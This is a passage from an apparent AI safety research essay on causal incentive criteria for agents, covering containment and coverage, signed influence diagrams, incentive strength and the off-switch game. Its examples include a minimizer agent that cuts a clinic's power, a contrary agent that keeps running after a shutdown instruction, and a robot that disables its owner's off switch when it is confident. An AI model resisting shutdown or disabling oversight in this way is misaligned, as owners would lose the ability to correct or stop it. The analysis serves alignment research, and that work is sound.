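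Even this combination can reject a good agent. If the principal wants a message to arrive by email or by text and doesn't mind which, an agent that sends both has no ICI on either one, so it fails coverage. Testing the two messages together would make more sense here.

Coverage is also harder to check than containment. A graph can only rule ICIs out, so it can establish containment but not coverage. If no path leads from the decision through a valued variable to the agent's utility, the graph shows that coverage fails. Showing that coverage holds requires the model's parameters as well.

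Coverage is also a weak requirement. An ICI in one context is enough, so a recommender that earned utility from fit on Mondays and no utility on other days would pass. Carey's extra condition is just as easy to meet. A chatbot that stayed on only for one in a thousand of the users who wanted it would not be shutting down indiscriminately, but its average value would be only 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. Requiring an ICI in every context where the decision affects a valued variable would exclude the Monday recommender, but not an agent that cared very slightly about fit every day.

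The first recommender also meets the coverage condition, even though it sacrifices fit. It has an ICI on fit because it would have got 7 clicks instead of 6 if its posts had been just as provoking but had fitted the user as well as plain ones. It fails the intention version of coverage, because changing fit was not part of its reason for showing provoking posts.

### Two remaining questions

*Misaligned by Design* (2025), a study of incentives in machine learning, treats aligned objectives as almost certainly necessary for alignment but questions whether they are sufficient. For example, weighting a classifier's errors by how much they harm people may weaken its incentive to make the predictions that are best given those harms. It is not obvious whether containment and coverage are necessary for alignment, or whether they are sufficient.

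The two conditions are not sufficient for alignment, since the greenhouse system meets both and still sets the wrong temperature. It is not yet known how badly a principal could fare with an agent that meets both but wants the opposite of what the principal wants, or gives the same variables very different weights.

An aligned agent may have incentives on variables its principal doesn't value. The coffee robot fails strict containment because it needs beans, but its owner would need them too. If an agent with exactly its principal's utility function can fail this test, then failing it does not prove misalignment.

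## Why the criteria do not show the direction of an agent's influence

The greenhouse system in the previous section targeted a temperature six degrees too high. An agent can meet the same conditions while optimizing for the exact opposite of what its principal wants.

Suppose a clinic's utility $W$ is 1 if the clinic has power and 0 if it does not. An agent controls the power switch, and its decision $D$ is 1 (on) or 0 (off), so $W = D$. An agent with utility $W$, the *maximizer*, leaves the power on, while an agent with utility $-W$, the *minimizer*, turns it off.

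Both agents have the graph $D \to W \to U^A$, with another arrow from $W$ to the clinic's utility $U^P$. Both have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $W$, because if $W$ took the value it would have under the other decision, the maximizer's utility would fall from 1 to 0 and the minimizer's from 0 to −1. $W$ is the only chance variable in the graph, and the clinic values it on both the strict and the broad reading, so both agents meet the containment and coverage conditions.

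No graphical criterion can distinguish an agent that maximizes a utility function from one that minimizes it, because reversing the function's sign neither adds nor removes an arrow. *Causal Diagrams*, which discusses causal graphs in epidemiology, explains more broadly that an arrow shows that a causal relation exists but not whether it is positive or negative.

### The agent's own gain

Knowing the functions and probabilities doesn't help if we use them only to check for an ICI, because an ICI requires only that two expected values differ. We could keep the sign of the difference instead. For an alternative decision $d$, the agent's own gain through $X$ is

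$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U^A - U^A_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the maximizer and 0 − (−1) = 1 for the minimizer. The two differences must have the same sign. All of the decision's effect runs through $W$, so $U^A_{W_d}$ is the utility the agent would get by choosing $d$, and an optimal agent cannot do better by choosing differently.

The gain can be negative when the decision also has other effects. Suppose a driver can make a trip that gains 5 and burns fuel worth 2. The driver makes the trip, for a net utility of 3. If the trip had burned no fuel, the driver would have got 5, so the gain through fuel is 3 − 5 = −2. The driver therefore has an ICI on fuel, even though they would rather save the fuel they burn. Ward and colleagues describe the ICI as a test of whether optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)" from control over a variable, so a loss like the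 driver's also counts.

A second driver also gains 5 from the trip, plus another 2 because it likes burning fuel. It would get 5 instead of 7 if the trip burned no fuel, so its gain through fuel is +2. The sign of a driver's gain through fuel shows whether burning fuel hurts or helps that driver, but not how the driver affects the fuel's owner.

### Measuring the principal's utility along the path

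To find that out, we can let the agent follow its own optimal policy and measure the principal's utility instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U^P - U^P_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The maximizer's effect on the clinic through $W$ is 1 − 0 = 1, and the minimizer's is 0 − 1 = −1. For the two drivers, suppose the principal is an employer who gains 5 from the trip and loses the fuel.

| Agent | Variable | Agent's gain through it | Principal's gain through it |
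|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Power | +1 | +1 |
| Minimizer | Power | +1 | −1 |
| Driver who wants to save fuel | Fuel | −2 | −2 |
| Driver who wants to burn fuel | Fuel | +2 | −2 |

A mismatch between the two columns is a warning sign that an agent may be working against its principal. A negative number in the last column does not show this by itself. The first driver wants exactly what the employer wants, and the trip is worth the fuel. Both drivers make the same trip, and the employer gains 3 from each. But if the trip's value fell to 1, the first driver would stay at home, while the second would still go and the employer would lose 1.

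*Counterfactual harm (2022)* is a precedent for this kind of measurement. It compares an action with a default action and defines the action's harm and benefit along chosen causal paths. "Indirect harm" runs through an intermediate variable, "direct harm" does not, and "total harm" includes every path. Measuring harm and benefit separately also keeps them from canceling out, as they can in the formula above, which takes an average. For example, if a decision leaves half of a recommender's users better off by 2 and the other half worse off by 2, the average is zero.

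The sign of an agent's effect on its principal's utility can depend on which alternative decision is used for comparison. The greenhouse system sets the temperature to 24 degrees, which gives the grower a utility of −6. Compared with the 18 degrees the grower wants, which would give a utility of 0, the system's effect is −6. Compared with 30 degrees, which would give −12, its effect is +6.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm (2022)* deals with this by adding a default utility to the model. An outcome harms someone only if it is worse for them than an alternative and below the default. If the default is an unheated greenhouse at 10 degrees, with a utility of −8, the system does not harm the grower. If the default is a competent gardener who gets within 3 degrees, it does. The modeller must also choose whose utility function to use. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's utility function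 and the child's may give different answers about whether the refusal harms the child.

This repair requires the model's functions and probabilities, the agent's policy, the principal's utility function and a baseline. Someone who had all of these could calculate directly how well the policy serves the principal, without mentioning incentives. The path measurement also identifies where the conflict lies, which designers need to know if they want to change the agent's objective.

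### Goal-directedness without a direction

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness also gives the maximizer and the minimizer the same score, log 2 ≈ 0.69, for the utility function $W$. Multiplying the utility function by −1 reverses the order of the utility levels but does not change the set of most random policies used for prediction, so the score stays the same.

The suggested correction makes the score negative if the agent does worse than one that chooses at random. A random switch would give the clinic 0.5 on average, so the maximizer scores 0.69 and the minimizer −0.69. An overseer can calculate the corrected score from the agent's behaviour and the principal's utility function, without knowing what the agent wants. The baseline again has to be chosen, and an agent that does better than chance for its principal may still be aiming at something else.

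### The contrary responder

Response incentives have the same limitation. In the stop-or-go game, an agent that gets 1 for disobeying has the same response incentive as an obedient one.

We can measure the principal's utility instead of the agent's. Suppose the principal gets 1 when the agent follows the instruction and 0 otherwise. An agent that could not see the instruction would follow it half the time, so the principal would average 0.5. If the agent can see the instruction, the principal's average rises to 1 with the obedient agent and falls to 0 with the contrary agent. Seeing the instruction therefore raises either agent's own average utility by 0.5, but it changes the principal's by +0.5 with the obedient agent and −0.5 with the contrary one.

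A principal who noticed that the agent was contrary could say "go" whenever it should stop. This would work if the agent reacted only to the words, but not if it inferred what the principal wanted and did the opposite. The principal might notice the problem only after an instruction to shut down had caused the agent to keep running.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis makes only a "binary distinction" between agents with an incentive to respond and agents without one. They propose a finer analysis of when agents respond appropriately, which they call causal mechanism design, as future work.

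### Intending particular outcomes

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention goes further than the ICI because it identifies the outcome an agent intends as well as the variable. It distinguishes the maximizer, which intends the power to be on, from the minimizer, which intends it to be off. A principal can then compare the intended outcome with the one they want.

The comparison has to take account of the circumstances. In one example, a spy who has infiltrated an enemy navy signals its submarines, wanting them to sail into a minefield that may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends them to go east when the mines are in the east and west when the mines are in the west. A loyal officer would intend the reverse in each case. If the mines are equally likely to be on either side, both send the submarines east half the time and west half the time, so a list of intended directions would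 be the same for both. Identifying the spy requires knowing which direction each intends for each location of the mines.

Intention also separates the two drivers. The driver who likes to burn fuel intends to burn it, because burning fuel and making the trip are together the reasons for driving. The other driver does not intend to burn it, because even if the fuel were certain to burn anyway, staying at home would yield −2, less than the 3 from driving. But someone who owned the fuel and gained nothing from the trip would lose 2 with either driver, so a principal cannot tell from an agent's intentions alone whether its side effects will be helpful or harmful.

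The graph does not help with this repair, because intention has the same graphical criterion as the ICI. The repair requires the principal's ranking of the outcomes in each setting, and either the agent's utility function and beliefs or experiments that reveal its intentions.

### Signs on the arrows

Another approach is to add the direction of each influence to the graph. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013, a reissue of a paper from the 1980s) labels each arrow in an influence diagram with a plus if raising the first variable tends to raise the second, and a minus if it tends to lower the second. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows. If all the paths from a decision to utility have the same sign, the best choice is obvious without any numbers.

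In the clinic, the arrows from the switch to the power and from the power to the clinic's utility are both positive. The arrow from the power to the agent's utility is positive for the maximizer and negative for the minimizer. Turning the power on therefore raises the clinic's utility in both models but raises the agent's utility only for the maximizer, so the signed graph distinguishes the two agents, while the original graph does not.

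It also supports a guarantee that holds across many models. If every path from the decision to either utility is positive, the highest available decision is best for both the agent and the principal. But a plus sign also allows for no effect, so an indifferent agent might still choose a different decision.

VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, set a demanding condition for giving an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ a positive sign: raising $X$ must never lower $Y$, whatever the values of $Y$'s other parents and its exogenous variable. We cannot establish this from data, because we see each case under only one value of $X$. They therefore define a weaker version, in which raising $X$ never lowers the probability that $Y$ exceeds any given level, again whatever the values of the other parents. We can establish this version from data on all the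 variables in the graph.

Many arrows have no sign even in the weaker sense. In the variant of the recommender where agitation adds 2 clicks for half the users and removes 2 for the other half, a calm user clicks on provoking posts twice, and an agitated user clicks 4 times or not at all. Agitation raises the chance of more than 3 clicks from 0 to one half, but lowers the chance of more than 1 click from 1 to one half. If 51% of users clicked more when agitated, the arrow from agitation to clicks would still have no sign, although agitation would raise the average number of clicks.

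### Paths that oppose each other

Even when every arrow has a sign, the sign of the total effect may be ambiguous. Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give the example of a flu shot, which improves a person's well-being by making flu less likely but reduces it by causing pain. One path is positive and the other negative, so the sign of the total is ambiguous. The ambiguity spreads to anything that depends on the total, such as a decision whether to see a doctor.

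The recommender whose designers care only about fit has this structure. Provoking posts raise agitation, which increases clicks, but they also lower fit, which reduces clicks. If agitation adds 4 clicks, the agent shows provoking posts, and if it adds 0.5, the agent shows plain ones. Both models have the same signed graph, so the graph does not show whether the agent will act for or against the designers, even though provoking posts can only lower the fit they care about. At most, it shows that agitation gives the agent a reason to act against the designers.

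*Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs (2013)* notes that resolving the ambiguity requires knowing the relative strengths of the competing influences. Liu and Wellman's algorithm calculates with probabilities only until the sign becomes clear. On random networks of ten nodes, it still had to eliminate about 70% to 85% as many nodes as a full calculation. They also prove that finding the sign is NP-hard, so in the worst case it may be no easier than doing the full calculation.

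Signs can still narrow the options. Wellman considers a doctor who can test for a disease, treat it, or make treatment depend on the test result. The signs rule out all but three of the eight possible plans: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. The signs alone cannot settle which of these three is best, because that depends on how side effects weigh against the chance of a cure.

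### Signs that depend on the situation

An arrow can also lack a sign because its effect is positive in some conditions and negative in others. Suppose the greenhouse heater adds 2 degrees when it is on. If the greenhouse starts at 15 degrees, heating brings it closer to both the grower's target of 18 and the system's target of 24, so each gains 2. If it starts at 20, the system still gains 2, but the grower loses 2. A grower who watched the system only on cold mornings would think that it had the right target.

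*Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) replaces the question mark in such cases with a *situational sign*, which gives the direction of the effect in the network's current state. Once we observe the variables that cause the reversal, the effect has an ordinary sign again. For the heater, that variable is the starting temperature.

Renooij and van der Gaag (1998), in *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams*, instead add a sign for how two variables interact. In their example, removing a child's tonsils has a utility of 0.5. Leaving them in has a utility of 0.2 if the child has tonsillitis and 1 if not. The operation's effect is therefore ambiguous. But the operation and tonsillitis have a positive *additive synergy*, which means that

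$$u(\text{operate, ill}) + u(\text{don't, well}) \ge u(\text{don't, ill}) + u(\text{operate, well}).$$

The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.7. Since the operation must help in one case and hurt in the other, a positive synergy implies that it helps when the child is ill.

The same information distinguishes the obedient agent from the contrary one. For both agents, going is good after one instruction and bad after the other, so both models have a question mark on the arrow from the decision to the agent's utility. But going and the instruction "go" have a positive synergy for the obedient agent, whose two sums are 2 and 0, and a negative synergy for the contrary agent, whose sums are 0 and 2.

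### Where the principal's signs come from

All of these repairs require some knowledge of the principal's preferences, which the causal structure does not supply. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) develops a theory of how much causal structure can reveal about a utility function. It defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as $u(x, y) - u(y)$, the amount that $x$ adds once $y$ is in place. The theory's main condition is that once we know a variable's direct effects, other variables that are not among its causes are irrelevant to the value it adds. For example, if we know whether an antibiotic will relieve a patient's symptoms and whether it will cause a bad reaction, a risk factor for that reaction is irrelevant to the value of giving the drug.

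The condition requires certain values to be equal, and they remain equal if we multiply the utility function by −1. Any graph compatible with a utility function is therefore also compatible with that function's negative, so the theory also cannot distinguish an agent that maximizes the function from one that minimizes it.

Vassend's method can, however, reduce the number of questions a principal has to answer. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million joint outcomes. If each variable has at most two direct effects, the method requires at most 20 × 2³ = 160 value judgements, though the principal also has to put them on a common scale.

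## Why the criteria do not show the strength of an agent's influence

Suppose a charity has ten units of money to divide between two clinics, A and B. If A gets $a$ and B gets $b$, the charity's utility is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit a clinic gets adds less utility than the one before. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a utility of $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$.

An agent with utility $w\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ chooses the split. Its utility is highest when $a = w^2 b$, where a little more money would raise it equally at either clinic. An agent with $w = 1$ wants what the charity wants. With $w = 3$, the agent gives 9 to A and 1 to B, and the charity gets $3 + 1 = 4$. With $w = 9$, if the money is divisible, A gets 81 times as much as B and the charity gets about 3.49.

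All three agents want both clinics to have more money, as the charity does, so they influence the shares in the right direction. They also have the same graph, in which the decision affects both clinics' shares and the shares affect both utilities. Each agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on both shares, so each meets the containment and coverage conditions. If the agent with a weight of 9 had to use whole units, it would give all ten to A. It would still have an ICI on B's share, because its utility would rise if B received its share from another split while A kept all ten.

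A program that picked one of the eleven whole-number splits at random would give the charity 4.09 on average. The agent with a weight of 3 therefore serves the charity worse than chance, although it cares about the right things in the right direction.

The charity never gets less than $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ in this example, but other principals could lose almost everything. If every patient needed treatment at both clinics, the charity's utility would be the smaller of the two shares.

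| Agent's weight on A | Split | Charity's utility, sum of roots | Charity's utility, smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 and 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 9.88 and 0.12 | 3.49 | 0.12 |

The last column approaches zero as the weight grows, and the graph stays the same throughout.

### Presence and strength

Everitt and colleagues write that their results will not help with comparisons such as "the relative strength of different incentives". Carey adds that establishing strength requires knowing how strongly the variables affect one another, which the arrows do not record. The theorem in *MONA*, for example, shows that the agent can have an ICI on both its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not which of the two matters more to it.

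Carey encountered the same difficulty when working on shutdown, because a user's safety depended on exactly how the system responded to instructions. Carey therefore advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

### How often an admitted incentive is present

It is still unknown how often a model lacks an incentive that its graph admits. Carey suggests adapting the argument about d-separation in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013), a reissue of a 1995 paper.

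Two variables that a graph connects can still be independent if the effects along different paths cancel. Meek considers every possible assignment of probabilities to a graph of discrete variables. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation that some assignments violate. The solutions of such an equation have no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a curve has no area. A finite graph has only finitely many of these accidental independences, so their combined volume is also zero. If we draw the probabilities from any smooth distribution, the chance of an accidental independence is zero.

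A similar proof for ICIs looks feasible. The recommender variant lacked an ICI on agitation only because opposite effects on two equal groups of users cancelled exactly. The two expected values in the definition of an ICI are equal only if the model's probabilities and payoffs satisfy a polynomial equation, which the copying model from the completeness proof does not satisfy.

Such a proof would assume that the probabilities and payoffs vary freely. But designers choose payoffs, so they could deliberately create an exception, such as the penalty of 4 that exactly cancelled the clicks from agitation in the discussion of impact measures.

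The analogy with Meek's result fails for response incentives. Suppose an agent observes whether $X$ is 0 or 1 and then picks one of two decisions, and its utility depends on both $X$ and the decision. If we draw the four payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution, each decision is equally likely to be the better one for each value of $X$. Half the time, the same decision is better for both values, so the agent has no use for the observation and there is no response incentive, even though the graph admits one. Changing the payoffs slightly will not usually create one.

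Intention can also be absent across a whole range of models. The recommender whose provoking posts were more appealing had neither kind of intent to agitate users. Because each test failed by a margin of 2 clicks, small changes to the model's numbers would not change that result.

### Almost always present, but often weak

An incentive that is almost always present may still be too weak to matter. Meek remarks that near violations are the interesting issue when researchers infer graphs from data, because a very weak dependence is hard to distinguish from none. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) notes that the zero-volume argument does not carry over to near violations. If the possible effects are unbounded, the volume of models with a dependence below some threshold may not shrink to zero as the threshold falls.

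Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured this volume for linear models whose arrows have weights between −1 and 1. In the simplest case, one variable affects another directly with weight $a_{13}$ and indirectly through a third with weights $a_{12}$ and $a_{23}$, so their covariance is $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$. The weights that make this zero form a surface in the cube of possible weights, and those that make the correlation small form a thick layer around it. Uhler and colleagues found that such layers can fill a surprisingly large part of the space, even for ten variables with two neighbours each on average and a correlation threshold of 0.01.

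This figure counts a model if any one of its many connections is weak, so it does not imply that most connections are weak. A simpler calculation is more relevant to incentives. Suppose a decision between 0 and 1 affects utility only through a chain of variables, and each arrow multiplies its input by a random weight between −1 and 1. The size of the ICI on any variable in the chain is the absolute value of the product of the weights. It is almost never exactly zero, but it is below 0.1 in 33% of models if the chain has two arrows and in 60% if it has three.

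### Three measures of strength

One natural measure is the *size of the indirect effect*, which is how much utility the agent would lose if $X$ took the value it would have under another decision. Another is the *gain from control*, which is the value of control introduced earlier. The numbers below are for the three agents that divide the charity's money, assuming that a clinic can receive at most ten units.

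| Weight on A | Loss if A got nothing | Loss if B got nothing | Gain from control of A | Gain from control of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 9 | 28.29 | 0.35 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The indirect effects show that the second and third agents favour A. Only the ratios within a row are meaningful, because multiplying an agent's utility by ten would multiply every entry in its row by ten without changing what the agent does. Even the ratio overstates the second agent's bias. It is 9 to 1 for a weight of 3, because it reflects A's larger share as well as the larger weight.

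The gain from control does not show the bias. An agent that could fund one clinic by other means would give all ten units to the other. Both clinics would get ten units either way, so the gain from controlling A's funding equals the gain from controlling B's, whatever the weight.

A third measure would be the agent's *degree of influence*, which Everitt and colleagues leave to future work to quantify. If it means how far an agent could move a variable, the three agents again have the same influence, since each can give either clinic anything from nothing to ten units. If it means how far the agent does move the variable from a baseline, they differ, because they move A's share by 0, 4 and 4.88 units from an even split. Carey suggests a version of this second definition for impact incentives, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution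 differs from another. Like any impact measure, it does not capture how much the change matters to the agent or its principal.

This example allows a more direct calculation of the agent's weight. At a split of 9 and 1, a little extra money would raise the charity's utility three times as much at B as at A. An agent that weighted the clinics equally would have moved money to B, so its weight on A must be 3. The calculation uses only the agent's choice and the charity's utility function, but it assumes that the agent is optimal and differs from the charity only in this weight.

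### Why experiments do not identify the indirect effect

The indirect effect is the most informative of the three measures but the hardest to estimate. For the recommender, we would need to know how often users would click on provoking posts if each user were as agitated as plain posts would have left them. An experimenter can show someone plain posts and measure their agitation, or show them provoking posts and control their agitation, but cannot do both to the same person at the same time.

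Let $Y(a, m)$ be a person's outcome when an experimenter sets the treatment to $a$ and the intermediate variable to $m$, and let $M(a')$ be the value that person's intermediate variable would have under treatment $a'$. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the indirect effect depends on how $Y(a, m)$ and $M(a')$ vary together from person to person, but no data contain both for the same person when $a \neq a'$.

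An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose provoking posts agitate everyone and get 6 clicks from each user. If the experimenter keeps users calm while showing them provoking posts, half click 4 times and half never click. Plain posts leave half the users calm and agitate the other half. They get 3 clicks from any calm user and 7 from any agitated user. That averages 5 clicks per user, fewer than the 6 from provoking posts, so the recommender shows provoking posts.

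The indirect effect depends on which users plain posts leave calm. It compares the 6 clicks that provoking posts average with the clicks they would average if users' moods were what they are after plain posts. If the users left calm are the ones who would click 4 times on provoking posts when calm, that second average is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, and the indirect effect is $6 - 5 = 1$. If they are the ones who would never click when calm, the average is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 6 = 3$, and the indirect effect is $6 - 3 = 3$. Every experiment that assigns posts and moods gives the same results in both cases.

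The standard remedy is to assume *cross-world independence*, meaning that $Y(a, m)$ and $M(a')$ are independent. The users who stay calm after seeing plain posts would then be a random half of all users, and the indirect effect would be 2. A SCIM has this assumption built in because its exogenous variables are mutually independent. The assumption is reasonable if the diagram includes every common cause of agitation and clicks, such as a user's temperament. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) points out that no experiment could falsify such an assumption.

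*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), a method for choosing which experiments to run, classifies another cross-world quantity as an assumption for the same reason. This is the probability that physical activity is both necessary and sufficient to cause diabetes in a given person. No trial can measure it, but an analyst can assume it is zero on the grounds that exercise does not cause diabetes.

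Even without such an assumption, the data limit how large or small the indirect effect can be. In the example, it must lie between 1 and 3, so the experiments show that the recommender has an ICI on agitation but do not determine the size of the effect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) describes such bounds for cases where the treatment, the intermediate variable and the outcome are all binary.

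Carey notes that response incentives and impact incentives also involve cross-world quantities, which depend on what would have happened to the same person in two different worlds. This matters little when we only want to use the graph to rule out an incentive, but it matters when we want to know the incentive's strength. We can't count on getting the strength from the agent's own causal model either, because Richens and Everitt's theorem implies only that a robust agent has a causal model of the effects of interventions, not of cross-world quantities.

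### What experiments can measure instead

One substitute is the *randomized interventional effect*. The experimenter assigns each user a mood at random, in the proportions that plain posts produce, rather than the mood that plain posts would have caused in that user. In the example, a randomly chosen half of the users would be agitated, provoking posts would average $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 4$ clicks, and the effect would be 2. An experiment can measure this effect, but the true indirect effect may be 1 or 3.

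This substitute can even indicate an incentive that does not exist. Suppose provoking posts agitate half the users, but those users' clicks do not depend on their mood. The other half would click 4 more times if agitated, but no post can agitate them. Then no post changes anyone's clicks by agitating them, so the recommender has no ICI on agitation. But if the experimenter agitated a random half of all users, half of those agitated would click 4 more times. The measured effect would be $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ click per user.

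Another substitute is to split the decision into two parts and study their *separable effects*. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that this requires a treatment whose components normally occur together but could in principle take different values. If a post's picture affected only the user's mood, and its headline affected clicks only in other ways, an experimenter could pair a provocative headline with a plain picture. This would be a real version of the two copies of the decision in Everitt and colleagues' thought experiment. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) proves that when a treatment can be split this way, the randomized effect equals the natural indirect effect. But a provocative headline probably agitates people too, in which case the split would not isolate agitation.

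*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) determines which counterfactual quantities an experiment can sample directly. In one example, auditors want to know whether a system that issues speeding tickets from video penalizes certain car colours. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers react to the colour. The auditors therefore film a blue car and edit the footage to make the car red. The system sees a red car travelling at the speed it had as a blue one, which is the combination the nested counterfactual describes.

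The general result assumes that a person or thing can go through each causal mechanism only once. Even if experimenters can send a different value of a variable to each of its direct effects, they cannot sample a combination that requires the same variable under two different conditions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same test and adds a practical method, which is to randomize the inputs and keep only the cases that match the required combination.

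By this rule, experimenters can measure the average size of an ICI if they can send a separate value of the decision along each of its paths. They can get the average of $\mathcal{U}$ from one group and the average of $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ from another, so they don't need both values from any individual. A response incentive is harder to measure because it compares the same agent's decision with and without an intervention while everything else stays the same.

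A program is an exception, since one can run it again with the same random numbers. Similarly, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2025) infers random noise that could have led a model to text it has already produced, then uses the same noise to generate what an altered model would have written. This could help measure how an AI agent responds to an intervention, but nobody can rerun the agent's users in the same way.

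### Incentives in language models

Su recently proposed *incentive elasticity*, which measures how much an agent's behaviour responds to an incentive. It is zero for an incentive that plays no part in the agent's decision, such as a budget the agent cannot spend. In Su's experiment, describing incentives in the prompt made no detectable difference, but a policy for allocating resources to the agents as they worked raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

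More resources can make an agent more capable without changing what it is trying to do, so the resulting gain is weak evidence about motivation. Su proposes removing the resources, the checks on the agent's work, and its continuation in the role one at a time to separate their effects.

A model can also represent an incentive strongly even when the incentive has little effect on its choices. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found this in a base version of the Qwen2.5 language model playing simple games. The researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked the incentive to choose one action over another, then pushed the activations along it. In the Qwen models, this moved choices towards the favoured action only in games where one action was better whatever the other player did. Results for Llama models were mixed,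 and pushing their activations in a random direction also had some effect. An overseer who measured only the internal signal could overestimate an incentive's influence on behaviour.

### Dividing a utility function into parts

Vassend's causal theory of value offers a way to compare weights by dividing a utility function into one term for each variable, all on the same scale. Each term is the value its variable adds given that variable's direct effects. The terms are $\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{b}$ for the charity, and $3\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{b}$ for the agent with a weight of 3. Comparing them shows that the agent gives $\sqrt{a}$ three times the weight the charity does.

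The graph determines which terms exist and which need revising when causal knowledge changes, but not how large they are. The principal has to supply the sizes for its own utility function, and someone has to know or infer the sizes for the agent's.

Vassend also requires the graph to include every effect that two variables share. If each patient needs both clinics, the graph must therefore include the number of patients treated. A charity that left it out might value each clinic's money separately and miss that most of A's nine units do nothing while B has only one.

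## Why instrumental incentives persist when agent and principal share a utility function

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) is defined without reference to the principal. The coffee robot would need beans even if it had exactly its owner's utility function. The path from its decision through the beans to utility would remain, so by the path criterion the graph would still admit an ICI on the beans.

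A perfectly matched agent therefore fails the strict reading of the containment condition whenever it needs something its principal does not want for its own sake. It always passes the broad reading, whatever it does to the variables on which it has an ICI, because those variables are all ancestors of its own utility, which is also the principal's.

Ward and colleagues treat the ICI as a formal version of an *instrumental goal*, a goal that an agent pursues only as a means. Researchers have worried most about the instrumental goal of staying switched on, which an agent may pursue because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

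### An off switch that matters only through the outcome

Suppose a robot is about to carry out a task that is good for its owner (worth 10) with probability 0.6 and bad (worth −10) otherwise. The owner will look at the plan and press an off switch if it seems bad, but misjudges 10% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. A stopped task is worth 0. The robot can leave the switch alone or disable it first. The robot and its owner share a utility function, and neither cares about the switch except for its effect on the task.

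If the robot leaves the switch alone, a good task goes ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the expected utility is 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. Disabling the switch yields only 6 − 4 = 2, so this robot, which is unsure about the task, leaves the switch alone.

Suppose another robot knows that the task is good, and its owner wrongly stops good tasks 30% of the time. Leaving the switch alone yields 7 on average and disabling it yields 10, so this robot disables it.

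| Robot | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch | Loss if the switch were in the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Certain | 7 | 10 | 3 |

Both robots have an ICI on the switch, with the same sign and size. Measuring the principal's utility along the path identified the agent that turned off the clinic's power, but here it gives 3 for both robots, because robot and owner have the same utility function. The ICI shows that the switch's state matters to the robot, but not whether the robot will defer or resist. Intention distinguishes the two robots, since the unsure robot intends the switch to work and the certain robot intends it not to.

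More generally, if the task is good with probability $p$ and the owner misjudges it with probability $e$, leaving the switch alone yields $10(p - e)$ and disabling it yields $10(2p - 1)$. The robot leaves the switch alone when the owner is less likely to be wrong than the task is to be bad ($e < 1 - p$), disables it when $e > 1 - p$, and is indifferent only when $e = 1 - p$. Removing the ICI by design would make the robot indifferent, so the unsure robot would lose its reason to keep the switch working.

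### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a more general version. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can also propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth $U_a$ to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. Only the human knows $U_a$. If the robot waits, the human allows the action with probability $\pi(U_a)$. The robot's incentive to wait is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two options:

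$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

The main theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" assumes a rational human, who allows the robot's action if its utility to the human, $U_a$, is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Let $\Delta$ be how much more utility the robot expects from waiting for the human's decision than from the better of acting at once and switching itself off. Then $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, if the robot expects 6 from waiting, 2 from acting at once and 0 from switching itself off, then $\Delta = 4$. Waiting has value for the same reason information does, because the human's decision reveals whether $U_a$ is negative.

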